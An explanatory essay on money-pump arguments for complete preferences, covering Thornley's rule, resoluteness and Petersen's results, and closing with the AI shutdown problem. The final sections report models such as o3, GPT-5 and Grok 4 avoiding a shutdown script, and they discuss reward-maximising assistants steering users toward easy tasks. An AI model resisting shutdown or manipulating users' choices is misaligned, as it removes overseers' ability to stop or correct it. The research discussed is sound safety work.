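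1. Swap the 10 for the 9. The difference is only 1, so she is willing.
2. Swap the 9 for the 7.5. The difference is 1.5, so she is willing again.
3. Swap the 7.5 for the 10, for a fee that she counts as 0.4 of a mark. The 10 is worth 9.6 to her after the fee, which is 2.1 more than the 7.5, so she accepts.

She now has her original voucher back and has paid 0.4 for it. She doesn't yet mind this loss, because 9.6 is within 2 of 10. But the dealer can repeat the trades, and after six rounds she will have paid 2.4, which is more than 2, so she would rather have kept her voucher and never traded.

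Leila cannot rank nursing against music. Suppose she has a place on a course that leads to a slightly better-paid nursing job (A). She is willing to swap it for a place to study music (B), and then to swap that for an ordinary nursing place (A-minus). If she makes both swaps, she ends up with a place she thinks is worse than the one she started with, even though she has paid no fee.

The last of Ines's trades is the only one in which either woman *prefers* what the dealer is offering. In the others, she is willing to swap but would be just as willing to refuse, and a single refusal would have protected her. Gustafsson accepts that non-forcing pumps like these are poor ways to exploit people. A dealer may want Leila to end up with A-minus, but if she keeps the music place, he has only exchanged one place for another.

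The dealer could add a bonus to make Ines prefer the swap. If she were exactly indifferent between the two restaurants, a penny would be enough. But she wouldn't prefer the 9 to the 10 unless the bonus were worth more than 3 marks, which is far more than he could recover in fees. Gustafsson and Thornley both use this test to distinguish indifference, which any small improvement turns into a preference, from a *preferential gap*, which can remain after a small improvement. By this test, Ines's near-ties are preferential gaps, like Leila's inability to rank her careers.

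### Never take less than you have turned down

Thornley's solution is never to choose an option that you think worse than one you have already turned down. Leila may swap A for music, but she may not then swap music for A-minus, because she has already given up A. Ines may swap the 10 for the 9, but must then refuse the 7.5, because it is more than 2 marks below the 10. She therefore never reaches the point where she would pay to go back. A dealer could still talk her into small losses, but could never get her more than 2 marks below the best option she had turned down, and she does not mind a loss of that size.

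Thornley proves that the rule never makes agents act against their preferences if their strict preferences are transitive, they know which trades are coming, and they can predict their own later choices. Suppose an agent has turned down A and has only B and C left. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by excluding B, as worse than A, and leaving it with C, which it likes even less. By transitivity, C is then also worse than A. An agent that saw this coming would have kept A, so it would never face that choice.

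### May past choices matter?

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. He assumes that only the options still available should guide a choice, a principle he calls *decision-tree separability*. Once Leila has swapped A for the music place, A is no longer available, and having had it is as irrelevant as money she has already spent. On this view, taking A-minus at that point would not be irrational.

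He thinks the mistake was the first swap. It could not lead to anything Leila prefers to A, and it might lead to A-minus, so she should have been cautious and kept A. But the same caution exposes her to a more elaborate pump. Suppose she has a nursing place at the full salary and receives up to four offers, which stop as soon as she accepts one:

| Offer | What she gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
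| 1 | Nursing at £500 a year below the full salary |
| 2 | Nursing at £1,000 a year below the full salary |
| 3 | Music |
| 4 | Music, with an extra £500 a year in fees |
| None accepted | Nursing at the full salary |

Suppose also that none of these sums is large enough to settle her choice between the two careers. We can work backwards from the last offer:

- At the fourth offer, she might accept or refuse, because she cannot rank the two options.
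- At the third, refusing might leave her with music and higher fees, and could not bring her anything she prefers to music. A cautious person would accept.
- At the second, she is therefore choosing between nursing at £1,000 less and music, and might take either.
- At the first, refusing might leave her with nursing at £1,000 less, and could not bring her anything she prefers to nursing at £500 less. She accepts.

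She has given up £500 a year, although she could have kept her full salary by refusing every offer. This pump is forcing, unlike the simple swap of A for music and then music for A-minus.

But it fails if Leila follows Thornley's rule. She will not accept music with higher fees after turning down music, or nursing at £1,000 less after turning it down at £500 less. Refusing the first offer will therefore lead to either music or nursing at the full salary. Neither is worse than nursing at £500 less, and nursing at the full salary is better, so she refuses.

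So Gustafsson's case for complete preferences depends on whether Leila may let her past choices affect her present one. He considers six ways of being *resolute*, or sticking to a plan, and raises good objections to several. If someone prefers to abandon a plan, following it anyway seems irrational. If she can escape exploitation only by changing her preferences, her original preferences seem faulty.

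His objection is weaker against someone who sticks to a plan only as long as she does not prefer to depart from it. He accepts that she never acts against her preferences, but argues that departing from the plan would still not be irrational, since her reasons for adopting it no longer apply.

That may be right, but it would not help anyone exploit her. If Leila reaches the fourth offer, she must choose between two options that her preferences do not rank, and sticking to her plan is at least as sensible as tossing a coin. Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, so it matters to him that she is permitted to depart from the plan. But a prediction about capable agents depends only on what they will do, and an agent that always sticks to its plan avoids the loss even if rationality does not require it to stick to the plan.

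Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that the success of such rules casts doubt on separability, and therefore on whether rationality requires complete preferences. This dispute also affects the other conditions because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that preferences are complete. Gustafsson's money pump against strict cycles doesn't require that assumption.

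### Do the gaps close over time?

People who follow Thornley's rule may begin to look as if they had complete preferences. Once Leila has swapped A for music, she will refuse A-minus, as she would if she preferred music to A-minus.

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why not subagents* that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. They imagine an agent as a committee in which each member has a utility function and can veto any trade it ranks as a loss. A committee that had A-minus would refuse to swap it for music, even though it could then have swapped the music for A, which every member prefers to A-minus. Thornley replied in a comment on the post that this veto rule is only one way to choose with incomplete preferences, and a short-sighted one, because it judges each trade on its own.

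Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, applies the rule to whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the currently acceptable plans and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. Petersen proves that nobody can force this agent into a sure loss, and that it never voluntarily accepts one or passes up a sure gain. The result also holds under uncertainty, as long as the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

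Petersen also argues that the agent's preferences stay incomplete. Suppose a hungry and thirsty mule cannot compare hay with water, and each is five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way and still doesn't prefer one to the other. If an agent meets options it had never considered, its earlier choices may close some of the gaps in its preferences, but Petersen proves that it will always leave some options unranked.

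A commenter on Petersen's article objected that the agent still completes its preferences, but all at once at the start. The objection doesn't matter for understanding Leila's motives, since she still doesn't think music is better than nursing. It matters more to an engineer who wants an agent not to care whether people switch it off, because the agent might settle at the start on a plan to stay switched on.

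Gambles may also cause trouble for agents with incomplete preferences. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody argues that any plausible theory of choice with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it includes the principle that we should not disprefer an option that never does worse than its alternative. Thornley's proof assumes transitivity, so it would not apply to an agent that followed such a theory. The agent would have to give up the principle or find some other protection against exploitation.

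### Which desires are at risk?

Nobody can use Colin as a money pump, because his cravings have a fixed strength. He would pay to swap water for beer, and beer for whisky, but would then stop because there is nothing he wants more. He ranks the drinks in the opposite order when he judges which is best, so by his own judgement he would have paid twice to make himself worse off. This is not exploitation in the sense used in money-pump arguments, where losses are measured by what a person prefers and not by what he thinks best. Those arguments therefore give Colin no reason to start wanting what he judges best.

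Sam is also safe from exploitation. A buyer might persuade him to exchange an offer of 95 for one of 80, since he needs only 80, but he would never pay to get the 95 back, so he loses only money he doesn't care about.

Cravings that depend on the menu make an agent easier to exploit. Suppose Colin prefers water to beer except when he can smell chips. A barman can bring out chips, charge him to swap his water for beer, clear the chips away and charge him to swap back. If Colin doesn't anticipate this, the barman can repeat it all evening.

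Viktor, who will take any flat at least as good as the average of those on offer, has a similar problem. Suppose he already has a flat he marks 10. An agent shows him two others, marked 6 and 0, and he is willing to move to the 6. If the agent then withdraws the worst flat, Viktor must choose between the 6 and the 10. He will accept only the 10, even for a fee worth 3 marks, so he ends up with 7 instead of the 10 he started with.

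Thornley's rule would protect Viktor, but only by changing how he chooses. When he sees only the two flats, he takes the 10, so by that standard the 6 is worse. Under the rule, he could never take the 6 after turning down the 10, however bad the third flat was. Ines and Leila can follow the rule and still settle for less than the best or choose between careers they cannot rank, but Viktor would have to start taking the best flat available.

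The stallholder, who accepts any gamble that averages at least 10, can also lose money. Suppose she will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and 6 if it lands tails, an average of 8. A dealer offers to raise the heads payment to 12 for a fee of 0.5. She accepts, because her average rises to 8.5. If the coin lands heads, she has 11.5 after the fee, and since 10 is enough for her, she is willing to give the dealer another 1.5. She ends up with the same 10 on heads as before, but 5.5 instead of 6 on tails. Like Leila, she could avoid this by planning not to give the money away.

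The traveller who would give up 9 for a one-in-a-million chance of a ticket home violates continuity. A dealer could take the 9 from her at almost no risk, but her loss is not certain because she might still win the ticket. Gustafsson admits that his argument for continuity is only "almost a money-pump argument".

### Is it worth becoming a maximiser?

The philosopher Adam Bales, whose argument Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, points out that even if a money pump would work, exploiters would need to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the right goods to trade. They could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, which also work on perfect maximisers. Meeting the conditions of expected utility therefore protects an agent less than it might seem to.

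Bales also argues that removing inconsistencies to become a maximiser takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as learning about financial markets. Exact maximisation may also require too much computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly work out choices that satisfy the conditions.

An agent may also not want to change its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing a successor with consistent preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to move from C to A, which the original agent considers worse.

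Company boards are under strong pressure to make good decisions, yet, as Bales notes, many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. This shows that exploitable preferences need not ruin an organisation. But boards follow agendas and are reluctant to reopen old decisions, which may protect them much as Thornley's rule protects Leila.

Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation may make agents more consistent, especially in situations they often meet, without turning them into maximisers everywhere. The experiments on language models fit this modest prediction better than the original one, since they found few cycles in the largest models' answers but uneven responses to small improvements. These experiments did not offer the models a series of trades, so any gain in consistency may not have come from pressure to avoid exploitation.

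### Agents that do not mind being switched off

The prediction that capable agents will become maximisers matters to AI safety partly because of the *shutdown problem*, which is how to build a useful agent that will let people switch it off. A maximiser will often have a reason to resist being switched off, because an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by continuing to run.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains a theorem that Thornley proved in 2024 about when agents will interfere with their off button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that the agent doesn't care for its own sake whether it has interfered with the button. Such an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody does, and will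 press the button itself if it prefers what would happen afterwards.

Thornley therefore proposes building agents that have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. The agent needs a preferential gap rather than indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer to stay on if doing so offered any small advantage. It would have preferences only between histories of the same length. For example, it might prefer collecting three coins in five steps to collecting two coins in five steps, but have no preference between either of these and collecting one coin in two steps. If the risk of exploitation forced capable agents to complete their preferences, this design would not last, so Thornley and Petersen needed to show that an agent can keep its gaps without accepting sure losses.

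Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Thorstad describes, trained agents of this kind to collect coins in simple grid worlds. Moving onto a button changed how long the game lasted. The researchers scored each agent's *neutrality* with the formula

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability that the agent gives to each possible length, and Σ means adding up the results for all the lengths. With two possible lengths, an agent that makes both equally likely scores 1, and one that makes the longer game 90 per cent likely scores about 0.47. They also scored *usefulness* by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of the same length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

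Thorstad objects that this design reduces performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 10 in a long one. A maximiser would always choose the long game, whereas a perfectly neutral agent would choose each game half the time and collect 5.5 coins on average. The neutral agent would still get a perfect score for usefulness. The more an agent could achieve by running for longer, the more performance it loses by being neutral.

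Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist being switched off. Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem doesn't settle how likely that is, because it leaves out what an agent learns when someone asks it to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares about what people want would take it into account. A defender of Thornley could reply that we don't yet know how to make sure an agent cares about what people want.

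Thorstad also discusses tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who warned thirteen models that a script would shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Most of these results suggest that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, not that they were maximisers protecting their own existence, although Grok 4's results are harder to explain this way.

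*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further than Thornley and argues that safe agents *must* have incomplete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not go that far, but they extend Thornley's proposal from shutdown to changes of task. A general-purpose assistant that tries to maximise its reward across all its tasks has an incentive to steer its user towards easy ones. They suggest giving it complete preferences within each task but none between different sequences of tasks, so that it would work hard at whatever the user chose without trying to influence the choice. They admit that it is unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.
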